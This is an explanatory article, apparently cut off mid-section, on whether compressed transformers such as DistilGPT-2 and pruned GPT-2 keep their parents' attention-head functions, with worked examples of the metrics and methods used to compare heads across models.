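# Do compressed transformers keep the internal functions of their full-size parents?

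## What are the internal functions of a transformer, and how is one made smaller?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Large ones are expensive to run, so developers often make smaller versions, either by removing parts of a trained model or by training a smaller model to match the original's outputs. They usually judge the result by its accuracy on benchmarks or by its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Both measure output, so a smaller model could match the original's scores and still compute its answers differently.

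Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their answers. Much of its work on transformers concerns attention heads, the units that move information from one token to another. Researchers have worked out what many individual heads do in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. DistilGPT-2 is a compressed version with 6 layers of 12 heads. It has 82 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the original, according to Hugging Face's documentation page, *DistilGPT2*. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, but they are still useful because GPT-2 small has long been the standard model for this kind of research, so DistilGPT-2 can be compared with a parent that has been studied in detail.

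### The residual stream, the MLP and the attention head

Inside a transformer, each token has a list of numbers attached to it, 768 of them in GPT-2 small. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers exchange information through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as a sum:

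stream after layer n = initial encoding + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + MLP output) of layer n

This structure makes it possible to cut components out of a transformer. Removing one deletes its terms from the sum, and the model still runs. But every later component that relied on those terms now receives a different sum, so the removal can impair components that were not themselves changed.

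Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies a token's 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072 values, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get 768 numbers again. The 3,072 intermediate units are the MLP's neurons.

A head computes three short vectors from each token's stream: a query, a key and a value. It then compares queries with keys to produce its attention map A:

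A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + mask)

Q and K hold the queries and keys, one row per token, and QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two match. Each query and key has d entries, and d is 64 in GPT-2 small. The mask is 0 for the current and earlier tokens and minus infinity for later ones. Softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by the total for its row, so each row sums to one.

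Suppose the third token in a four-token text has a query whose dot products with the four keys are 16, 0, 8 and 24. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives 2, 0, 1 and 3, and the mask replaces the 3 with minus infinity. The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 0, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives the finished row of weights, 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 and 0. Without the mask, 64% of the weight would have gone to the fourth token, which comes later in the text.

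### What a head does

A head's function has three parts, and the attention map shows only the first, which is which tokens the head attends to. The second is what the head copies from those tokens. It averages their value vectors, weighted by the map, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two parts are completely separable, since the query and key matrices determine where the information comes from and the value and output matrices determine what moves. The third part is the effect on the model's output, which also depends on what later components do with the information.

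Two heads can have nearly identical attention maps and opposite effects if one writes the negative of what the other writes, as some heads in GPT-2 small do. Conversely, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments from 2019 in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically and got the same predictions. A similar map in a compressed model is a reason to suspect that a function has survived, but confirming this requires intervening on the head.

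### Why some heads need an earlier layer

The best-studied function of an attention head is induction, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) defines induction heads as heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to output it. In the sequence A B C A B, an induction head at the second B attends to C and raises C's score as the next token.

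A single head cannot do this. At the start, the stream at C encodes only C and its position, so a query for "B" from the second B would match the first B and not C. A previous-token head must first copy information about the first B into the stream at C. The key at C then encodes that the previous token was B, and the query matches it. The previous-token head must be in a lower layer because all heads in a layer read the same input and cannot use each other's output.

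*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer to solve the task. The two-layer transformer needs only one head per layer. Removing layers can therefore break a function even if the head that performs its last step remains.

### Two test tasks

Most of the evidence on compressed models comes from two tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 small were already known.

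The first is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Chance is 50% because there are two names to choose from, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) note in *What Survives Distillation?*, which compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2. A model that scores well below 50% systematically prefers the wrong name.

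In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the task to 26 heads of seven types. The table labels each one by layer and head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9 and the last layer is 11.

| Head type | Heads in GPT-2 small | Where it attends | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" back to the first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came before it |
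| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | From the second "John" to the first | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | Gives the same signal by the induction route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Steers the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
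| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the final "to" to the names | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies; four closely resemble name movers | Takes over when the name movers are missing |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, eliminates the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The name movers copy whatever they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated these heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers just as consistently lower the score of the name they attend to. It is unclear why the model has them, but the researchers speculate that they hedge against confident mistakes.

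The longest route through the circuit has four steps, each in a later layer than the one before: previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover. DistilGPT-2 has enough layers for four steps, with six in total, but it lacks layers 6 to 11, where GPT-2 small has all of its S-inhibition heads and name movers. A student that solved the task in the same way would need to perform those two functions in earlier layers.

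The second task is Greater-Than. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is valid. They scored it by the total probability on valid endings minus the total on invalid ones, and GPT-2 small reached 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%. Seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) attend to the start year and carry it to the final position. The MLPs of layers 9, 10 and 11 make the comparison, with input from the MLP of layer 8. So IOI depends mainly on heads passing information to other heads, while Greater-Than depends on heads passing a number to MLPs. The two circuits share heads 5.5 and 6.9, which act as induction heads in IOI and carry the year in Greater-Than, so a head's role in one task may not be its only role.

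Studies disagree about which heads belong to these circuits and what they do. In their distillation study, Faumi and Sumanathilaka count heads 10.6 and 11.2 as name movers, while the original work lists them as backups. For Greater-Than, *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), a companion study of pruned models, lists heads 0.1, 1.5, 9.1, 10.7, 11.0 and 11.10. Only 9.1 is among the seven above, though 0.1 appears in an extended version of the original circuit. A claim that "the circuit" survived compression therefore depends on which version of the circuit was used. The circuits also do not automatically carry over to bigger models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influence the output, but some of them did not attend to either name.

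### Four tools for testing a head

Logit difference is the usual metric for IOI. A logit is the raw score the model gives a candidate token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and it ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. On the prompts Faumi and Sumanathilaka use, the intact model averages 2.94 and gets 94.8% right, and these figures are the baseline for their compressed models.

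Ablation switches off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues used averages because later components can come to depend on a head's usual output level, and zeros gave noisy results. Their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when they ablated the heads outside it. Ablation can also understate how much a head matters. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. They also found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so even this circuit is an incomplete account of how the model does the task.

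Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. If the answer changes, the component carries information that matters to the answer. Patching the four S-inhibition heads with their activity from sentences in which Mary and John had swapped roles moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" instead. Path patching, a narrower version, changes only what one component sends to another.

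Direct logit attribution splits the logit difference into one contribution per head. This works because the final scores are computed from the residual stream, which is a sum, although the rescaling step just before the output has to be approximated. For the intact GPT-2, Faumi and Sumanathilaka's study of pruned models reports +3.58 for the name movers, −2.09 for the negative name movers, +0.43 for the backups and +0.38 for the S-inhibition heads. The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads are all within 0.09 of zero. These heads contribute by changing what later heads do, but direct logit attribution measures only what a head adds to the output directly.

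### Ways to make a transformer smaller

Width pruning keeps every layer but makes each one thinner. To remove a head, engineers delete its share of the query, key, value and output matrices. To remove a neuron, they delete its input and output weights in the MLP. The simplest rule for choosing what to remove is magnitude, which discards the units with the smallest weights. Removing hidden dimensions is more invasive because it narrows the residual stream, so even if every head remains, each one reads and writes fewer numbers. Single heads are harder to remove cleanly from newer designs than from GPT-2. Llama 3, for example, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

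All of this is structured pruning, which removes whole units. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero wherever they are, so every head nominally remains in place.

Depth pruning removes whole layers. The remaining layers are still compatible because they all use a residual stream of the same width, so layer 7 can take layer 4's output as input even when layers 5 and 6 are gone. Each layer removed from GPT-2 small takes 12 attention heads and an MLP with it, and reduces the maximum number of sequential steps the model can carry out.

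In distillation, a smaller student model trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just on the token that came next. DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2 small, then trained for a week on eight GPUs to predict the next token and match the teacher's probabilities. It started with some of the teacher's attention heads, moved to new depths, but neither training objective directly rewarded it for keeping those heads' functions.

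Developers of nested models train one set of weights so that several sub-networks within it, such as the first half of the neurons in each layer, also work as standalone models. The user picks a size when running the model, so nothing needs to be cut after training. A small version has exactly the same weights as the corresponding part of the large one and was trained to work without the rest.

Whichever parts a developer removes, it matters a great deal whether the model is trained again afterwards, which is called recovery training. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not update the weights after pruning their models. This tests what the surviving heads do when the stream they read has changed, without the effects of further training, but it can make the damage look more permanent than it would be in practice, since recovery training might repair some of it. Recovery training also makes the evidence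 harder to interpret. Once the weights have changed, a head that performs its old function may have kept it throughout or learned it again, and a function that appears in a different head may have been rebuilt from scratch. DistilGPT-2 had a week of further training, so any difference between its heads and those of GPT-2 small reflects both that training and the missing layers, and comparing the two finished models cannot separate these causes.

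## How can attention maps from models of different sizes be compared?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and DistilGPT-2 has 72, so it is not obvious which of the parent's heads are missing from the student. A researcher has to decide which heads to compare and how to score each pair, and either choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the student kept the parent's functions.

Attention maps from models of different sizes can be compared if the models split text into the same tokens, as GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 do. For a text of 50 tokens, a head's map is then a 50 × 50 table in both models, whatever their width and depth. The heads' output vectors are harder to compare, because the same position in a vector can mean different things in two models.

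### Which head to compare with which

The simplest rule pairs layers with the same number. In a student with half the layers, this compares the last layer with the middle of the parent. Proportional pairing matches layers at the same relative depth instead. Faumi and Sumanathilaka multiply the student's layer number by 11/5 and list the resulting pairs as student layers 0 to 5 with parent layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. (Their formula rounds down, which would give 6 and 8 in place of 7 and 9, and they use those layers in one of their other comparisons.) They scored GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 under both rules:

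| Measure | Same layer number | Proportional depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between the maps of paired heads | 0.631 | 0.894 |
| Range of those cosines | 0.038 to 0.981 | 0.610 to 0.993 |
| Mean CKA between paired layers | 0.752 | 0.921 |
| CKA for the student's last layer | 0.314 | 0.790 |

Both columns compare the same models, but DistilGPT-2 seems to have lost much of its parent's internal structure with same-number pairing and to have kept most of it with proportional pairing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student compresses the parent's processing into fewer steps rather than stopping halfway. The last-layer figure is weaker support for this than it looks. Both last layers feed directly into the next-token prediction, and the student was trained to match the parent's predictions, so the two would probably be similar whatever happened in the earlier layers.

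Proportional pairing matches layers, but the 12 heads in each layer must also be matched. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 4 in one model need not correspond to head 4 in another that was trained separately. DistilGPT-2 is different because it began as a copy of some of its parent's layers. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the same two models and matched heads by inspecting what they attend to. On a task of continuing a number sequence, they matched 4.4 in the parent with 2.4 in the student, 7.11 with 3.11, and 9.1 with 4.1. Each pair has the same head number, and the layers fit the proportional scheme. On IOI, however, only one of their four pairs kept its head number, so even for these two models, a shared head number is only a first guess at a match.

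Researchers usually compare unrelated models without matching individual heads. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares 67 open models from 38 families by averaging their heads within ten bins of relative depth. This method works for any two models, but it cannot show what happened to a particular head.

Another approach is to score every head of one model against every head of the other and keep the best match. *IAM* (Zhao, Li and Zhao, 2025) did this to make Qwen2-72B more efficient by replacing some of its attention maps with maps from a smaller Qwen2 model. Replacing the maps in the second half of its layers with the best matches from Qwen2-7B raised its log perplexity from 2.136 to 2.414. Using maps from the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B raised it to 2.577. So the small models' maps could replace many of the large model's with a moderate loss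 in performance. But replacing maps in any of the first 16 of the 80 layers sharply lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The large model also kept its own value and output matrices, so the experiment tests where heads attend but not what they copy. *SmallKV* (2025) similarly reports that most heads of Qwen2-7B have a very similar counterpart in a smaller model, and that maps are more alike within a model series than across series.

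Best-match pairing always selects some head, even if none is a close match, and the more candidates there are, the higher the best score will be by chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-7B worked better than Qwen2-0.5B because it offered more maps to choose from. Faumi and Sumanathilaka reduce the problem by choosing matches on 500 prompts and measuring their similarity on 500 others. This catches accidental matches on particular prompts, but not heads that have similar maps across prompts and do different things. Several of their matches for the name movers were of this second kind.

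Heads can also be paired by how much they matter. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, wanted to train small Llama 3 models to imitate specific heads of a larger one, so they first needed to know which heads corresponded. They ablated each head in turn and paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal had the most similar effect:

distance = |(student intact − student without its head) − (student intact − teacher without its head)|

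Both effects use the student's intact score as the baseline, so that score cancels out and the formula compares the two models' scores after ablation, not how far each score fell. Suppose the teacher scores 85% and the student 72%, as two of their models did on one task. If removing a teacher head lowers the teacher's score by 15 points and removing a student head lowers the student's by only 2, both models end up at 70%. The distance is then zero, and the formula treats an important head and a nearly irrelevant one as a perfect match. If removing the student head also lowered the score by 15 points, the student would score 57% and the distance would be 13 points.

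The pairs this rule produced were only slightly more alike than other pairs. Before any training, the heads of the 1B student had an average CKA of 0.37 with their assigned teacher heads, compared with 0.30 to 0.35 with other teacher heads. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the mapping as heuristic, but training on it worked better than training on random pairs.

A corrected formula would still have a limit, because two heads can be equally important for different reasons. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in Qwen2.5-7B whose ablation damages arithmetic with clock times. Copying the most important head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control that copied activity between prompts with the same operation produced a larger rise of 1.338.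 The head therefore seems to carry general context from the prompt rather than the instruction to add, which the ablation result alone would not have revealed.

### Scoring a pair of maps

Cosine similarity is the most common score. It treats each map as one long list of weights and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

cosine(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

The cosine similarity between two lists of attention weights runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same pattern, because attention weights are never negative. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's mean, and it runs from −1 to 1.

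Jensen-Shannon divergence treats two rows p and q as probability distributions and measures how far each is from their average, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σpᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σqᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention rows is 0 if they are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they attend to no token in common. Entropy, −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the attention weight on token i, describes a single row. It is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when the head spreads its attention widely. Researchers compare two heads by subtracting one entropy from the other.

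All of these scores can mislead because many heads place most of their weight on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call it an attention sink. Consider two heads that divide the last token's attention over a five-token text as follows:

- Head A: [0.70, 0.02, 0.20, 0.04, 0.04]
- Head B: [0.70, 0.20, 0.02, 0.04, 0.04]

Apart from the first token, A attends mainly to the third token and B to the second. The sum of products is 0.5012, of which the first token supplies 0.49. The sum of squares is 0.5336 for each head, so the cosine is 0.5012 / 0.5336 = 0.94. Without the first token, it is 0.0112 / 0.0436 = 0.26. The other measures behave as follows, with the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one where necessary:

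| Measure | All five tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Difference in entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Aitchison distance | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Entropy fails completely here, because the two heads have the same weights in a different order.

Heavy attention to the first token, called an attention sink, often distorts comparisons between heads. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) tested ten models from five families by asking which of two heads was more similar to a third. Dropping the first token flipped between 17% and 47% of the answers, depending on the model. The paper also proves that if two attention rows each put at least 0.8 of their weight on the first token, their cosine similarity must be above 0.94. In the worst case, each head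 gives its remaining 0.2 to a different token, and the cosine is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. The average weight on the sink in Llama-3.2-1B is 0.84, so a cosine of 0.95 between two of its heads is almost no evidence that they do the same thing. Larger models also tend to have more heads with sinks, so a parent and its smaller version can differ in sink strength even if they divide the rest of their attention in the same way.

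Dropping the first token can also hide a large change, such as a head going from 40% to 95% of its weight on that token. Papamichalis and Ruane therefore recommend measuring the weight on the first token separately from how the rest is divided among the other tokens. Their preferred measure, the Aitchison distance, takes the logarithm of each weight, subtracts the row's mean logarithm, and computes the ordinary straight-line distance between the two resulting rows. For heads A and B, the logarithms differ in two places, each by ln(0.20 / 0.02) = 2.30, so the distance is √(2.30² + 2.30²) = 3.26. The squared distance splits exactly into one term for the first token and one for the others. But because the measure depends only on ratios, a change from 0.0002 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.02 to 0.2, even though weights as small as the first pair hardly affect what the head copies.

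Entropy can be split in a similar way:

H = H(sink versus the rest) + (1 − s) · H(among the rest)

where s is the weight on the sink. Heads A and B each have an entropy of 0.91, and 0.61 of that comes from the division between the first token and everything else. Papamichalis and Ruane found that when a 1B model's entropy fell during training, 95% of the drop came from a growing sink and not from sharper attention to other tokens. In a 70M model it was 30%. A difference in entropy between a parent and a compressed model could have the same cause.

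The figures for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 need to be read with this in mind. In their study of pruning, Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that GPT-2's heads put 0.421 of their attention on the first token on average. That is much less than in Llama, but probably enough to raise the mean cosine of 0.894. The causal mask raises it slightly too, since the first token can only attend to itself and the first row is therefore identical in every head. The average for randomly paired heads at the same depths would be a useful baseline. The two models' mean entropies, 2.001 and 2.094 bits, are close, but as the example shows, this is compatible with attending to entirely different tokens. (The pruning study gives GPT-2's entropy as 2.013 nats. A nat is 1.44 bits, so one of the two units is probably wrong.)

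Averages over heads can also hide very uneven damage. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned the 70% of GPT-2's heads with the smallest weights, the mean cosine similarity with the original maps fell to 0.524. The damage was concentrated in the removed heads, though moderate damage to every head could have produced the same mean.

Zhao and colleagues used each measure to choose substitute attention maps for Qwen2-72B, then checked how well the model still predicted text. With maps from Qwen2-7B, log perplexity was 2.414 for cosine, 2.427 for the sum of absolute differences, and 2.514 for straight-line distance. Pearson correlation did far worse, at 5.376. That gap is hard to explain, because every row of a map sums to one. All complete maps for a text of a given length therefore have the same mean, so Pearson correlation subtracts the same constant from each of them. The results favor cosine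 for choosing substitute maps, but they do not show that a high Pearson correlation between two heads is meaningless.

### Testing both models for a known type of head

Head-type scores avoid the pairing problem. Instead of asking which student head resembles head 5.5, a researcher gives both models the same test for induction and sees which heads pass. The standard test uses a sequence of N random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use N = 1,000 and define the score as

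induction score = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. With N = 5, the text is A B C D E A B C D E. The second A is token 6, and the formula takes its attention to token 6 − 5 + 1 = 2, the first B, which is the token that followed A last time. It does the same for the second B, C and D and averages the four weights. A perfect induction head scores 1.

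The score does identify heads that affect a model's predictions. Bajaj and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Five of the eight versions clearly tended to predict the token that had followed the earlier occurrence of a repeated token. Ablating the 100 highest-scoring heads substantially weakened this tendency in all five, while ablating 100 random heads usually strengthened it. But typical scores vary widely between models. The mean was 0.26 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 in that of Mistral-7B, so a cut-off of 0.4 would classify the average Mistral head as an induction head but not the average Qwen head. When the models differ in size, a fixed cut-off could therefore make it look as if induction heads had been lost, or hide a real loss.

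Other head types have similar scores. A previous-token score is a head's average attention from each token to the one before it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka score name movers by the last token's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the wrong one. This is a stricter test than general resemblance to a known name mover. Like the maps, these scores don't show what a head copies, and they can only detect functions that someone has already described.

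### Comparing representations and weights

CKA compares what two models compute, not where their heads attend. Both models process the same set of inputs, and for each model the researcher records one vector per input, such as the residual stream after a certain layer or the output of one head. The next step is a table of dot products between every pair of inputs, which shows which inputs the model represents as similar. CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables after centering. If X and Y hold the centered vectors, with one row per input, the linear version is

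CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The vectors can have different lengths, so CKA works even after someone has narrowed the residual stream. Rotating the coordinates or multiplying all of them by the same number does not change the result.

Changing the relative strength of features changes CKA. Suppose two models represent the same 100 unrelated features, but one gives them all equal strength and the other makes one vastly stronger than the rest. Their CKA approaches 1/√100 = 0.1, although both contain the same information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two representations that serve exactly the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise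 identical representations can also lower the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that scores can also be too high, because the standard estimator inflates them when there are few inputs.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka use a corrected estimator and 1,000 texts, so inflation is unlikely to explain their results. But they average the residual stream over all tokens before comparing, which hides much of what attention heads do. Their last-layer CKA of 0.790 therefore shows that the two models represent whole texts in broadly similar ways, but it is weak evidence about any single head. Wadhwa and colleagues apply CKA to the output of one head at the last token, which comes much closer to comparing functions.

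The projection kernel needs no inputs at all because it compares weights. In GPT-2 small, a head's output matrix can write to only 64 independent directions of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how far two such sets of directions overlap:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

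Here θ₁ is the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any direction in the other, θ₂ is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on. If two heads share exactly 10 directions and their other directions are all perpendicular, the score is 10. The maximum is 64, and two random sets would average 64² / 768 ≈ 5.3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues use the score within single models, mainly to find heads that read what earlier heads write. In GPT-2 small, for example, the score is high between the output of S-inhibition head 8.10 and the query of name mover 9.6, which agrees with the known IOI circuit. The score could also compare a head in GPT-2 with one in DistilGPT-2, because DistilGPT-2 took its 768 dimensions and initial weights from GPT-2. It would be meaningless for separately trained models, whose dimensions do not correspond, and undefined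 for models of different widths. The kernel also discards the size and sign of the weights, so the outputs of a name mover and another head would get a perfect score even if one were the exact negative of the other.

### A score that includes importance

Haskins and Adams combine similarity with ablation in a single alignment score for a whole model on a given task. It has three steps.

The first is to measure influence. They ablate each head and MLP in turn, record how far the mean logit difference falls, and divide by the largest fall in the same model. The most important component gets an influence of 1, and one whose removal doesn't lower the logit difference gets 0.

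Next, they match each parent component with the most similar student component of the same kind. For heads, similarity is the cosine between their average activations over the test prompts. For MLPs, it is the average similarity of the three main directions in which their activations vary. Several parent components may be matched with the same student component.

Finally, they multiply each pair's similarity S by how well the two influences agree, and average over all the parent's components:

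alignment = average of S × (1 − |influence in parent − influence in student|)

In a toy case, the parent has three heads and the student has two, S1 and S2. Removing S1 lowers the student's logit difference by 1.5 and removing S2 lowers it by 0.3, so their influences are 1.0 and 0.2.

| Parent head | Fall in logit difference | Influence | Best match | Similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
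| T1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | S1 | 0.95 | 0.95 × (1 − 0.0) = 0.95 |
| T2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | S1 | 0.85 | 0.85 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.765 |
| T3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | S2 | 0.90 | 0.90 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 |

The alignment score is (0.95 + 0.765 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.84.

T1 and T2 both match S1. S1 may perform both functions, or it may perform only T1's and resemble T2 because S1 and T2 are active at the same tokens. In the second case, the student has lost a function nearly as important as T1's, but the score is still 0.84. The formula gives the same result for a merger and a loss, so telling them apart requires an experiment on S1, such as patching in activity that changes only the information T2 carried.

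Requiring one-to-one matches does not fix this by itself. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs and DistilGPT-2 has 78, so half of the parent's components would have no match. If each counted as zero, the score could never exceed 0.5. When Haskins and Adams tried one-to-one matching on the number-sequence task, the score for this pair rose from 0.865 to 0.893, so the unmatched components evidently did not count as zeros. Unmatched components are the most likely to have lost their function, so leaving them out can make a student look closer to its parent.

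The average also weights every component equally, whether or not it matters for the task. Suppose 150 of GPT-2's 156 components have no influence and match equally uninfluential student components with a similarity of 0.95. The score would be at least 150 × 0.95 / 156 = 0.91 even if the student had lost all six components that matter. This may be why GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.918 on IOI, even though the student gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on that task.

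The method also has smaller problems. Averaging a head's activations over prompts removes whatever depends on the particular prompt, such as which name the head copied. Dividing by the largest fall hides whether the student depends more heavily on its most important head than the parent does. Wadhwa and colleagues also point out that a cosine between activations in two different networks has no inherent meaning, because each network's coordinates are arbitrary. The score is easier to defend for DistilGPT-2 than for unrelated models because DistilGPT-2 started with its parent's coordinates.

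### When several heads share a function

There is growing evidence that an attention head is often not a natural unit, although every method that compares individual heads assumes it is. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into simpler learned units, each of which attends to certain tokens and copies certain information. About 25% of these units were spread over several heads, and a single head could contain several units.

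In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found attention behavior shared across heads in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split the model's weight matrices into many simple parts, each of which can extend across all the heads in a layer. Head 1.1 gave most of its attention to the previous token, but much of this behavior came from one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights that acted together in several heads. Ablating that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query parts had very little effect. A researcher looking only for a previous-token head would have found head 1.1 but missed the other heads involved.

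Heads can also depend on each other in ways their average maps do not show. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies heads that put only about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token. Sharpening a head's attention often made the model worse when all the other heads were active. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that the heads work jointly.

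When several heads share a function, comparing attention maps one pair at a time can make the function look lost when it isn't. Suppose a head in the parent gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous token and 0.2 to the first token, and copies a negligible amount from the first token. After compression and retraining, four heads each give 0.2 to the previous token and 0.8 to the first, and all four copy the same information as the original. Together they write as much of it to the residual stream as the original head did (4 × 0.2 = 0.8). But the cosine similarity between the original map and each new one is 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47, and none of the four would pass a test for previous-token heads. Each would also look unimportant if ablated alone, although ablating all four together would reveal the function.

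Some functions depend more on individual heads than others. Induction seems to reside mostly in individual heads, so a missing induction head is better evidence of a real loss than a missing previous-token head.

Models of different sizes can be compared by first pooling attention over many heads, but pooled attention is similar even in unrelated models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* measures how much attention each token in a document receives overall. Each model's profile of these values correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, and at 0.02 with their consensus on a different document. The models came from different laboratories and had different training data, so a compressed model whose pooled attention matches its parent's may only be doing what nearly every language model does with that text.

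## Which attention heads remain when a model is made narrower?

Removing attention heads often reduces a model's accuracy only slightly. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether the heads worth keeping are the ones with recognizable functions. If they are, pruning will tend to preserve the parent's functions, and knowing what each head does will help engineers decide which to remove.

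The dispute began with translation models and BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT and the encoder of a translation model (the part that reads the source sentence) process a whole text at once, so their heads, unlike GPT-2's, can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT (train it further on one task) before testing it.

### Learned gates and importance scores

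Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models whose encoders had 6 layers of 8 heads. They found heads with three kinds of readable function:

- Positional heads give their largest weight to the token immediately before or after the current one, on the same side at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads point to a grammatically related word. In one model, the best head for linking a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common distance.
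- One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

To find out which heads the model needed, they multiplied each head's output by a gate g between 0 and 1 and continued training the finished model with a penalty on open gates. The obvious penalty is the number of heads whose gate is above zero. But a count changes in jumps, and training works by small adjustments, so it cannot reduce a count directly. Voita and colleagues instead drew each gate at random from a distribution that often lands on exactly 0 or 1, and trained the parameters of that distribution. The penalty then became the expected number of open gates:

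loss = translation loss + λ · Σ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

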